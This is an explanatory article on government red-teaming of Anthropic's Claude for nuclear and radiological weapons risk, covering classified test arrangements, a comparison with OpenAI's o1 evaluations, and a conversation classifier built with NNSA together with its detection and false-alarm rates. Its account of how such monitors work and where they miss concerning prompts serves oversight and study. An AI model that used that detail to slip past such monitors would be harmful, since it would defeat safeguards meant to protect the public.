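# Why Anthropic sought classified government testing of Claude for nuclear risk

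## What the nuclear agency tests, and how the testing began

In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began testing whether Claude, a large language model from the company Anthropic, could help someone build a nuclear weapon. NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The tests ran on computers that the government uses for Top Secret material. NNSA also looked at radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* disclosed the work on 14 November 2024 and reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model (one of the most capable models of the day) had run in such an environment before.

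Anthropic and NNSA have kept the results secret. Outsiders rely mostly on Anthropic's own posts and model documentation, along with a few statements by officials. It is also uncertain how much of the arrangement survives. Early in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that DOE had begun reviewing all its contracts with the company.

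### NNSA and Restricted Data

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. It oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that design and maintain American warheads. The department's *Nuclear Security* page describes the mission as covering both the stockpile and nonproliferation, which means stopping the spread of weapons and the means of making them. When the Claude tests became public, Wendin Smith, the agency's deputy undersecretary for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for NNSA.

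Both halves of that mission are relevant to testing a chatbot. Weapons designers can tell whether its answers about weapons are correct, and people who study would-be bomb-makers can tell whether a correct answer would help them overcome a real obstacle or only repeat what is available in any library. An AI company can hire good physicists, but the law keeps most of the knowledge these judgments require inside the government.

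That law is the Atomic Energy Act. Congress passed the first version in 1946, when it moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. It carried over the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information and gave the protected information a name, Restricted Data, as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts. The definition in the 1954 Act, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page reproduces, covers "all data concerning" three subjects:

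- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium and certain kinds of uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them under another section of the Act.

The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data does not mention who produced the data. Under the reading known as "born secret", a fact about weapons design is Restricted Data from the moment anyone works it out, even a private person who has never seen a classified page. Ordinary classification, by contrast, requires an official to decide that something is secret, and the executive order on classification limits that power to information with some tie to the government, such as information it owns or produced. DOE's regulations tend to support the "born secret" reading. An older text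 of the rule on identifying Restricted Data, in Chan Robles' *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, extends to "any person who might generate information" of this kind.

The government has rarely applied the born-secret doctrine to private parties. In 1979 it obtained a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the doctrine. In June 2001 DOE classified privately generated information about a new process for enriching uranium. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) called this the first such use of the Act in over twenty years and "a highly unusual infringement on freedom of speech", one that critics had attacked as unconstitutional. DOE itself described the doctrine as controversial in 2006, according to Cliffipedia's *Born secret*,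 an online encyclopedia entry. If the born-secret reading is right, a model that pieced together a weapons secret from open textbooks might have produced Restricted Data without having received any.

Access to Restricted Data requires a security clearance and a need to know the particular information. Scientists who work on weapons design hold a Q clearance, which DOE grants after a full background investigation. The lower L clearance gives access to only the least sensitive Restricted Data.

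### The test environment

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do something harmful. AI companies usually organise it themselves, using their own staff or outside experts under contract. Anthropic instead leaves any testing for nuclear and radiological risk to NNSA. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical document released with the model, states that the company runs no internal evaluations in this area.

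In outline, Anthropic supplies a copy of Claude, which runs in the Top Secret cloud that Amazon Web Services operates for the US government. Axios reported that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon to prepare the model for government use. NNSA staff, with DOE's national laboratories taking part, question Claude in that cloud and judge its answers. The isolation matters because the wording of a well-aimed question about weapons design can reveal a secret, and because testers may need to compare Claude's answers with classified facts. It would be unlawful to ask such questions or make such comparisons on Anthropic's ordinary servers.

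Anthropic writes that NNSA shares "only high-level metrics and guidance" with the company, to protect sensitive nuclear information. So Anthropic may learn broadly how a model did and what to do about it, without learning which answer worried the testers. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the company also told NNSA how it finds and reduces risks in the other CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and NNSA adapted those methods. The exchange later led Anthropic to build a filter for nuclear conversations, using a list of warning signs that NNSA had drawn up at a classification level low enough to share.

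The public accounts of these tests leave out several details, including which version of Claude NNSA used. For biological risks, Anthropic runs some tests on "helpful-only" versions, without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Such a test measures what the model knows. On the ordinary version, a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. The system card specifies which versions Anthropic used for its biology tests but not which version NNSA used for the nuclear tests. It is also unclear whether testers ever typed Restricted Data into the system. NNSA (2026) did not announce a cloud built specifically for Secret-level Restricted Data until 30 June 2026, two years after the Claude tests began. It built the cloud with Amazon and presented it as part of its general digital modernisation.

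Accounts of the work's purpose differ slightly. In March 2025 Anthropic described a search for "knowledge relevant to nuclear and radiological risk". A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's post on a DOE event for scientists gave a broader aim of finding out how language models "may contribute to or help to address" nuclear security risks. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, which sounds closer to preparing a product for a customer. These aims are compatible. Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that Claude could run on classified systems, and a week before the first disclosure it had launched a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies.

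### From the 2023 commitments to the first tests

The idea of testing AI models for weapons risks was already government policy by the time Anthropic and NNSA came to terms. In July 2023 seven companies, Anthropic among them, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to have their models red teamed by people inside and outside the company, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological dangers. That October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave DOE 270 days to plan tools for judging whether AI systems could produce outputs that pose nuclear threats, among others. The deadline fell in late July 2024. (Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

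It is less clear who approached whom. Anthropic writes that it "spearheaded" the partnership, which is the closest public statement to an answer, but it doesn't describe the first contact. NNSA has not contradicted this, though its officials have talked about the agency's expertise and said little about how the work started. Smith told Axios that NNSA was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". She also spoke of testing AI's ability to generate outputs that might represent nuclear or radiological risks, wording that closely follows the 2023 order. Anthropic may well have made the first move, but if it did, it approached an agency that was under instructions to build this kind of testing capability by a deadline.

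The published dates for the start differ slightly. The 2026 system card dates the formal partnership to February 2024. Anthropic wrote in an early 2025 post that in April 2024 it became the first frontier lab to work with NNSA and the laboratories on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment, and Axios also dates the red teaming of Claude 3 Sonnet from April. The most likely explanation is that the parties signed in February and needed about two months to get a model into place. However, Anthropic wrote in its August 2025 post on the filter that "last April we partnered" with NNSA, which moves the partnership itself to April. The year must be 2024, since the same post mentions a year of red teaming.

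By November 2024 the work was a pilot programme, due to run through February 2025, and had expanded to include a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic declined to disclose the findings but said it would share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests. Testing continued after the pilot. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that NNSA was evaluating Claude, in August that the evaluations were continuing, and in February 2026 that the partnership was still in place. It did not name the models involved in any of these later accounts.

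### The October 2024 memorandum

Three weeks before the disclosure, on 24 October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. Under it, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests for most dangers. The exception was nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE" (the Department of Energy), according to the text on GovInfo, the government's document service. A department press release the next day, *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), described NNSA as leading nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government.

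DOE received three deadlines. Within 120 days, acting mainly through NNSA, it was to "seek to develop" the capability for rapid, systematic testing. Biden specified that this should include infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data; regularly updated automated evaluations; an interface for human red teamers; and the technical and legal means to move companies' models into government facilities quickly and securely.

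DOE had 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish within 30 days of NNSA receiving the model at the right level of classification. Testers were to evaluate the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might reveal more of its ability. Within 270 days, and every year after that, DOE was to send the President a report that summarised each evaluation and judged whether the testing methods were adequate. The report also had to recommend any corrective action, and Biden specifically mentioned preventing unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. That is the clearest sign that the White House saw a model's output as a possible leak of nuclear secrets as well as a possible aid to terrorists.

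The Claude tests had already been running for six months, so the memorandum cannot have started them. It seems intended to make this kind of testing a permanent function, open to any company's model. The classified tests were also voluntary, so the memorandum did not require Anthropic or its competitors to hand anything over. All three deadlines fell after Biden left office in January 2025. Axios had asked in November whether such partnerships would survive the change of president, and this one did for at least the first year.

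### Did any test come before a release?

NNSA tested Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the public was already using them, though many people will assume that the government checks an AI for nuclear risk before its release. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet at the start of March 2024, and NNSA began red teaming it in April. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, and NNSA continued testing it until February 2025.

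Anthropic's own wording is consistent with this. In its March 2025 post, the company claims pre-deployment testing by the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, but makes no such claim about NNSA in the next paragraph. Biden's memorandum likewise asked the AI Safety Institute to test at least two models "prior to their public deployment or release", while NNSA's 30 days start when it receives the model, with no requirement that this happen before release.

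The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 comes closest to suggesting otherwise. The card concerns the decision to release that model, and in it Anthropic writes that it relies on partners for its nuclear assessments. If it relied on NNSA for that decision, NNSA had either seen some version of Opus 4.6 beforehand or supplied findings about earlier models that Anthropic believed still applied. Which of these happened is unclear from the card. The card gives more detail on biology, reporting that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, red teamed Opus 4.6 over one week. The nuclear passage gives no test dates and does not mention the model by name.

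No NNSA test is known to have preceded a model's release, though some may have, since both parties publish so little. The February 2024 agreement came some weeks before the release of Claude 3 Sonnet, which would have left time for an early test, but in every account the testing starts in April.

Late testing can still lead to new safeguards on a model already in use, as the filter shows, and it can warn a company what to look for in the next one. But the two Sonnet releases of 2024 were only about three and a half months apart. If NNSA had needed until July to reach a serious finding about the first, a more capable successor would already have been on sale. Secrecy probably causes part of the delay, since somebody has to move each new model into a classified system before a cleared tester can question it. The memorandum's request for quicker ways to transfer models suggests that the White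 House had seen the problem.

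## Anthropic's case that a company cannot judge nuclear risk alone

Anthropic said it went to the government because information about nuclear weapons is particularly sensitive, "which makes evaluating these risks challenging for a private ...". Its August 2025 statement did not explain why the sensitivity makes evaluation difficult. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct, but it leads to the conclusion that a company alone cannot evaluate these risks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

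### The argument from secrecy

A model's advice on weapons is dangerous only if it is right, or near enough to right to be useful. A confident wrong answer might even delay someone trying to build a bomb. Testers therefore need to know the correct answers to grade the model's. For parts of weapons design, those answers are Restricted Data, which most of Anthropic's staff may not see and the company may not keep on its ordinary servers. So the grading has to happen inside the government, on a system such as the Top Secret cloud that NNSA uses.

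Suppose a tester asks Claude how to get past an engineering obstacle, and Claude describes three approaches and recommends the second. A good physicist with no clearance finds all three plausible and marks the answer as low risk because it looks like a competent summary of textbooks. A weapons designer knows that a government laboratory tried all three decades ago, that two failed for reasons nobody published, and that the second worked. The designer therefore sees that the answer would save somebody years of failed experiments. The physicist could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If Claude had recommended the first approach in alarming detail, the physicist might have reported a serious risk even though that approach doesn't work.

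The designer also can't explain the grade. Telling Anthropic that the second approach is the right one would reveal the secret, and telling it which of a hundred answers caused concern might do so too. That would explain why NNSA gave the company only general metrics and guidance. Anthropic could not solve the problem by hiring a retired weapons designer, who would still be bound to secrecy and could not lawfully record the reasons for a grade in the company's files.

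Even an answer based on public sources can be hard for a company to judge. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. If a model did the same, a grader without a security clearance might not realise that the answer was secret, or even correct.

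Officials at Anthropic and NNSA have emphasized expertise more than secrecy in making this case. Marina Favaro, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told Axios in November 2024 that judging some of AI's national security risks took "unique expertise" found in the federal government. Favaro added that the work would help developers build stronger safeguards. Wendin Smith of NNSA made the same point about the agency's expertise, called AI "one of those game-changing technologies" and said testing it was a national security imperative. Expertise is a weaker reason than secrecy because a company can usually hire experts, though the law on Restricted Data makes this expertise hard to hire.

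The argument from secrecy also doesn't apply to all of the testing. A radiological weapon could use a source taken from a hospital or a factory, and much of the relevant information, such as where these sources are and how they are guarded, falls outside the legal definition of Restricted Data, even if it is sensitive for other reasons. Anthropic nevertheless leaves both nuclear and radiological testing to NNSA. The need for the government to run secret tests that a company can't run also doesn't justify the company running none of its own.

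### What OpenAI tested without classified information

OpenAI ran its own nuclear risk tests on its o1 model. In the *o1 system card* (December 2024), the company wrote that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, so it could not fully judge some of the steps in making a weapon. It added that a complete assessment would need the Department of Energy's help.

In OpenAI's tests, nine specialists with industry and government experience questioned a version of o1 that had no training to refuse, and rated each conversation as low, medium, high or critical risk. Of the 42 conversations, 32 were finally rated low and 10 medium. Four were rated high at first, but further experts reviewed them and lowered the ratings. OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, and the other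 had 87 harder questions that required expert or hands-on knowledge. The release version of o1 answered 70% of the harder set correctly.

The 70% is hard to interpret. A very low score would be reassuring, since a model that fails on unclassified expert questions is unlikely to supply the secret steps, but a high score only shows that the model knows most of what the questions cover. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, then repeated that this judgement was "limited by what we can test". Two months later, its *Deep research system card* used almost the same words for a research tool that scored 74% on the harder set. The card also cited physical obstacles, noting that fissile material is tightly controlled and that enrichment plants are expensive and difficult to hide.

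OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, reflects this difficulty. OpenAI sets danger thresholds for "Tracked Categories", such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and tests its models against them. The framework places nuclear and radiological risk in separate "Research Categories", which either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or pose no direct risk themselves. Nuclear weapons plainly pose a direct risk, so the reason is presumably that the risk is hard to measure. If a model did show worrying ability, OpenAI planned to strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified information handling". OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes nuclear risk in its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) category.

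This is good support for Anthropic's premise, because it comes from a competitor with nothing to gain from praising Anthropic's arrangement. It also shows what Anthropic gave up by running no nuclear tests of its own. OpenAI published scores, methods and a stated limit, all of which outsiders can examine. (OpenAI has its own links to the weapons laboratories. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* names it among the companies that worked with Los Alamos, which now runs frontier models on a classified supercomputer. That project uses the models for research and does not test them for risk.)

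### Anthropic's wider case for government testing

Anthropic has also argued for government testing for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the federal AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) said it wanted the government to be able "to rapidly assess any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic". Its example was R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. DeepSeek was unlikely to submit its model to the US government for testing, so the government needed to be able to test it on its own initiative.

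The proposals included several things that classified nuclear testing would need. Anthropic asked for classified computing, in the cloud and on government premises, and for a federal team with knowledge of both AI and national security. It also asked for faster security clearances for people in industry. The clearance request appeared in a passage about protecting AI companies from spies and thieves, but having more cleared staff at Anthropic would also let NNSA tell the company more about what it finds.

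Anthropic argued that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It said officials could not make that decision until they had the means to produce the evidence. Gathering evidence first makes sense, though it is also convenient for a company that would rather not face a mandate soon.

Nuclear risk had only a small place in Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic singled out biological and cyber dangers, and it wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop the evaluations in consultation with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security. It did not include the Department of Energy in that list. When the administration published its plan, Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its proposals,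 and it welcomed the emphasis on safety testing.

Anthropic's most detailed account of working with government testers concerns other agencies. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) described a year of work with the American and British testing institutes. Anthropic credited governments with deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. It gave the testers several versions of its models, from unprotected to fully safeguarded, along with internal documents and live scores from its filters. The two sides were in touch daily at critical stages. The testers found serious weaknesses, and one finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

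Anthropic concluded that such partnerships work best when technical teams cooperate closely and testers have deep access. The nuclear work can only partly follow that approach. The two institutes could show Anthropic exactly what had gone wrong, and its engineers could then fix it. NNSA often can't, because the relevant nuclear knowledge is classified, which is also why Anthropic needed NNSA's help. The success with the institutes is therefore evidence that government testers are useful, but weaker evidence that classified testing works equally well.

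Some of Anthropic's later statements are about other kinds of partnership. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) set up an advisory council of former senators and senior officials, some of them from the Department of Energy, partly to deepen its partnerships with government. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to deploy its models at the National Laboratories. This claim is about supplying the laboratories, which could use the models without testing them for risk.

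### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's main evidence that the partnership works is the classifier it built with NNSA. This AI system labels conversations about nuclear matters as concerning or benign.

NNSA staff had been red teaming Claude for a year when NNSA and Anthropic started work on a classifier. Based on that experience, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA could share this list with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

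Anthropic and NNSA then had to test the classifier without sharing NNSA's secrets or the conversations of Anthropic's users. Anthropic used synthetic prompts, which are artificial examples written for the test. It generated more than 300 of them, starting from sample prompts that NNSA supplied, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then made adjustments and repeated the cycle.

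The method works around the secrecy problem by looking for worrying conversations instead of judging Claude's answers. People can often notice that somebody is trying to solve a weapons problem without the secret knowledge they might need to judge whether Claude has solved it. An official can also say that a subject is worrying without revealing anything about it. However, some harmless-looking questions may matter only for classified reasons, and NNSA could not list them for Anthropic without revealing or at least hinting at those reasons. If such questions exist, the classifier will probably miss them, and a test made of prompts that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read would not reveal those misses.

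### The test results

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. All of its errors were therefore concerning prompts that it missed. Axios at first reported the errors as harmless conversations that the classifier had marked as harmful, then corrected its story.

The published percentages give a rough count of each kind of prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and those misses were 3.8% of the whole test, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were concerning. In a test of 300 prompts, that is about 219 concerning and 81 benign. The test may have been slightly larger, because 12 misses among 231 concerning prompts, in a set of 316, would match the published percentages and leave 85 benign prompts.

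A test of 81 benign prompts is too small to establish that false alarms are rare. If the classifier's true false alarm rate were 3.6%, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.964^81) of raising no false alarms in the test. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 3.6%.

This matters because concerning conversations are surely very rare. If, purely for illustration, 100 out of a million conversations on nuclear subjects were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of them at the detection rate in the test. The number of innocent conversations it flagged would depend almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

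| True false alarm rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | about 36,000 | about 1 in 380 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about half |

The real false-alarm rate may be far below 3.6%, but showing that it was under 0.1% would take about 3,000 benign prompts with none flagged, and Anthropic had fewer than about 100. The test was too small to support Anthropic's statement that the result suggested the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions."

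The prompts may also have been easier to classify than real conversations, since Anthropic described them as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. Anthropic adjusted the classifier between rounds and did not say whether the final figures came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used for those adjustments. If it reused prompts, the figures would somewhat overstate the classifier's performance.

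### The classifier on real conversations

The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some of the resulting conversations as concerning. Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews many flagged conversations together. A question about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious on its own, but like ordinary interest in the news when read with others about the same week's headlines.

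The second step makes the table above less worrying, because a crude first filter is acceptable if something accurate and cheap to run sorts through what it catches. Anthropic has not published how many conversations the classifier flagged or how many of those were harmless, so outsiders can't tell how well the two steps work together. The summaries can correct false alarms, but they cover only flagged conversations, so they can't recover a concerning one that the classifier missed.

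Anthropic offered one piece of evidence from live use about whether the classifier misses harmful prompts. During routine testing, some of its red teamers typed deliberately concerning prompts into Claude without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one because the red teamers did not know about the classifier. However, as far as Anthropic's account shows, they made no particular effort to look innocent, and a real weapons programme would.

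Anthropic also has to decide what to do about flagged users. In July 2026 it was advertising for an enforcement analyst "focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms", one of 32 openings for preventing misuse that Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted. Constantin's *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (2026) reported that the jobs paid in the mid to upper $200,000s and called for real-world expertise and the ability to think like an attacker. So Anthropic expects to make some nuclear judgements in-house. An analyst can often tell a worried student from a determined buyer of equipment without classified knowledge, but may still need somebody at NNSA to judge whether Claude's answer would really have helped the buyer.

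### Adoption by other companies

Anthropic offered the classifier as a blueprint that any AI developer could follow with NNSA's help. It planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

There is no public sign that any other company has adopted Anthropic's classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a group working to develop a shared understanding of nuclear threats, tests and safeguards. It links to a news story about the classifier but names no company that has adopted it. A competitor could still be using the method without the public knowing, because the Forum publishes material on this subject only after experts have checked that it won't help people who might misuse it. Copying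 the classifier may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. The software is relatively simple, but another company would also need NNSA to share the indicator list and spend staff time checking labels.

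## Where nuclear testing fits in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy first published in September 2023, to decide how strong each Claude model's safeguards should be. The policy came out five months before the partnership with NNSA began. Until February 2026, nuclear and radiological weapons were among the dangers that could require Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, and NNSA supplied the evidence about them. Anthropic then rewrote the policy and left those weapons out.

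### How the policy worked up to version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that Anthropic defined in advance. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to put that threshold's safeguards in place for it.

Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this test if its "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic then had to show, through a comprehensive assessment, that such a model was unlikely to reach any threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, apply the stronger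 safeguards, and check that the model did not also need the next level of safeguards.

Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the baseline for all its models. ASL-3 added defences against persistent attempts to misuse a model and against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by terrorists, criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold but could not rule this out. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

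### The two weapons thresholds

The policy had two thresholds for CBRN weapons. A model reached the lower one, CBRN-3, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic gave an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. A model at this level needed ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic added the CBRN-4 threshold in March 2025. A model reached it if it could substantially advance the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams, for example by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 safeguards for such a model and planned to describe them in a later update.

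Each threshold covered all four kinds of weapon together, so a model that helped enough with any one of them would presumably have crossed it. This limited the effect NNSA's findings could have. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the cutoff on all but one of the ASL-3 biology tests, and it would have needed ASL-3 safeguards even if NNSA had found that it posed no nuclear risk.

NNSA's evidence could have made more difference at CBRN-4, the threshold that best fits nuclear weapons. A person with a science degree and a chatbot's help would still lack plutonium, and OpenAI had cited this kind of physical obstacle when assessing its own models. A state programme may already have the material, money and engineers, and be held back mainly by gaps in its engineers' knowledge.

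### What Anthropic published about biology and about nuclear weapons

The RSP chapter of the Opus 4.6 system card has about twelve pages on biology but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk, because Anthropic leaves that testing to NNSA and withholds the results. The table lists some of the biology tests alongside NNSA's.

| Test | Result that would have raised concern | Result for Opus 4.6 |
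|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (ASL-3) | Above 0.80 | 0.79 and 0.90 |
| Virology questions with images (ASL-3) | At or above the expert average of 22.1% | 48.3% |
| Creative biology trial with 20 PhD biologists (ASL-4) | A significant gain over people with only the internet, and some participants fully succeeding | About twice the control group's score, but no plan that experts broadly judged likely to succeed |
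| Virology protocol trial with PhD-level experts (ASL-4) | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 |
| NNSA's nuclear and radiological tests | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Anthropic has disclosed details of its biology tests that outsiders can use to argue with it. In earlier rounds of the virology protocol trial, it treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which made the warning harder to trigger. People using the previous model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 failures, so a suspicious reader might think Anthropic moved the threshold because its models were approaching it. The change made no difference to the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. But they had three days for the task, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, which may be why they did worse with a newer model.

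Other groups review such judgements. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MCNAIR examined Anthropic's chemical and biological findings on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. It pointed out that the newest automated test it knew of for the higher threshold dated from May 2026.

Nobody outside the partnership can do the same for the nuclear tests. The public doesn't know how many questions NNSA asked, what score would have worried it, or what it compared the model's help against. Anthropic measures a model's help against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, when it first published the RSP. A tester who compared the model with the tools of 2026, including other chatbots, would find that the same answers gave less extra help.

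There are good reasons to withhold the results. If NNSA published a bad score, a would-be attacker would know which model to use. Publishing only good scores wouldn't solve this, because after NNSA had done so for several models, its silence about the next one would suggest a bad score. A fixed policy of publishing nothing avoids both problems.

But those reasons apply to the findings, and Anthropic could have described the tests without them. It did this in the card for the biology test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, giving the model's name and the question the testers asked but not what they found. A similar account of NNSA's work would have shown whether the agency had tested Opus 4.6.

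Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own. Secrecy laws would prevent it from running NNSA's tests, but its approach to chemical risks suggests that it might not have put much effort into nuclear testing even if the law had allowed it. Anthropic ran no specific chemical tests for the RSP either, and the reason it gave was priority. It concentrates on biological risks "with the largest consequences, such as pandemics" and relies on partners for the rest.

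### Deciding on evidence that Anthropic cannot inspect

Anthropic's biology and cyber teams, and a new team called Takeoff Intel, tested Opus 4.6 and reported on its capabilities. A separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed and criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided that Opus 4.6 had not reached CBRN-4.

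That conclusion covered nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. For biology, the two executives could ask to see the model's answers, question the graders and read the internal criticism, but for nuclear weapons they had only NNSA's summary. Their ruling on a CBRN threshold therefore relied partly on evidence that neither they nor the staff responsible for finding weaknesses in the case could inspect.

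The decision could still have been sound. Executives often rely on specialists whose work they can't check, and they could have acted on a plain statement from NNSA that Claude was well short of CBRN-4. But NNSA would have to have assessed the RSP's criterion, which was whether the model would substantially uplift a moderately resourced state programme, and neither party has said that NNSA uses Anthropic's thresholds. If NNSA instead measured, for example, how often Claude gave accurate answers on sensitive subjects, the executives would have had to judge the risk from state weapons programmes using that figure, without seeing the answers.

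The public also has not heard whether NNSA has seen the nuclear risk growing. Anthropic did give such a warning about biology, writing that "the margin for future rule-outs is narrowing" and that it expected later models to be harder to assess.

No known document makes NNSA's findings a condition of release. Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the required safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger. Anthropic itself judged whether a model met these conditions. In the Opus 4.6 card, the company wrote that NNSA's evaluations "inform the co-development of targeted safety measures", which suggests that they shape safeguards more than release decisions. A worrying report from NNSA should still have counted under version 2.2, since Anthropic had to treat a model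 as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, but Anthropic decided whether the report was worrying enough.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February, later in the month it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company explained that the overall danger depends on every AI developer, and that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful competitors carried on. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also stopped listing specific controls for future safety levels. Under the new policy, developers of more dangerous models should instead make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

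The new policy has a table of four thresholds. The first keeps almost all the wording of CBRN-3, including the mention of an undergraduate degree, but replaces "CBRN weapons" with "chemical and/or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The second covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. The table in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers the same four subjects in revised wording. Neither table mentions nuclear or radiological weapons. The closest reference is in the threshold on automated research, which gives "weapons development" as an example of a field in which very fast progress could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for that threshold only in AI research.

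Anthropic does not explain the omission in either version. The change log describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasoning. The entries for the four later versions record changes as small as corrected typos, but none mentions nuclear weapons. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also notes that the new policy gave no explanation, and suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

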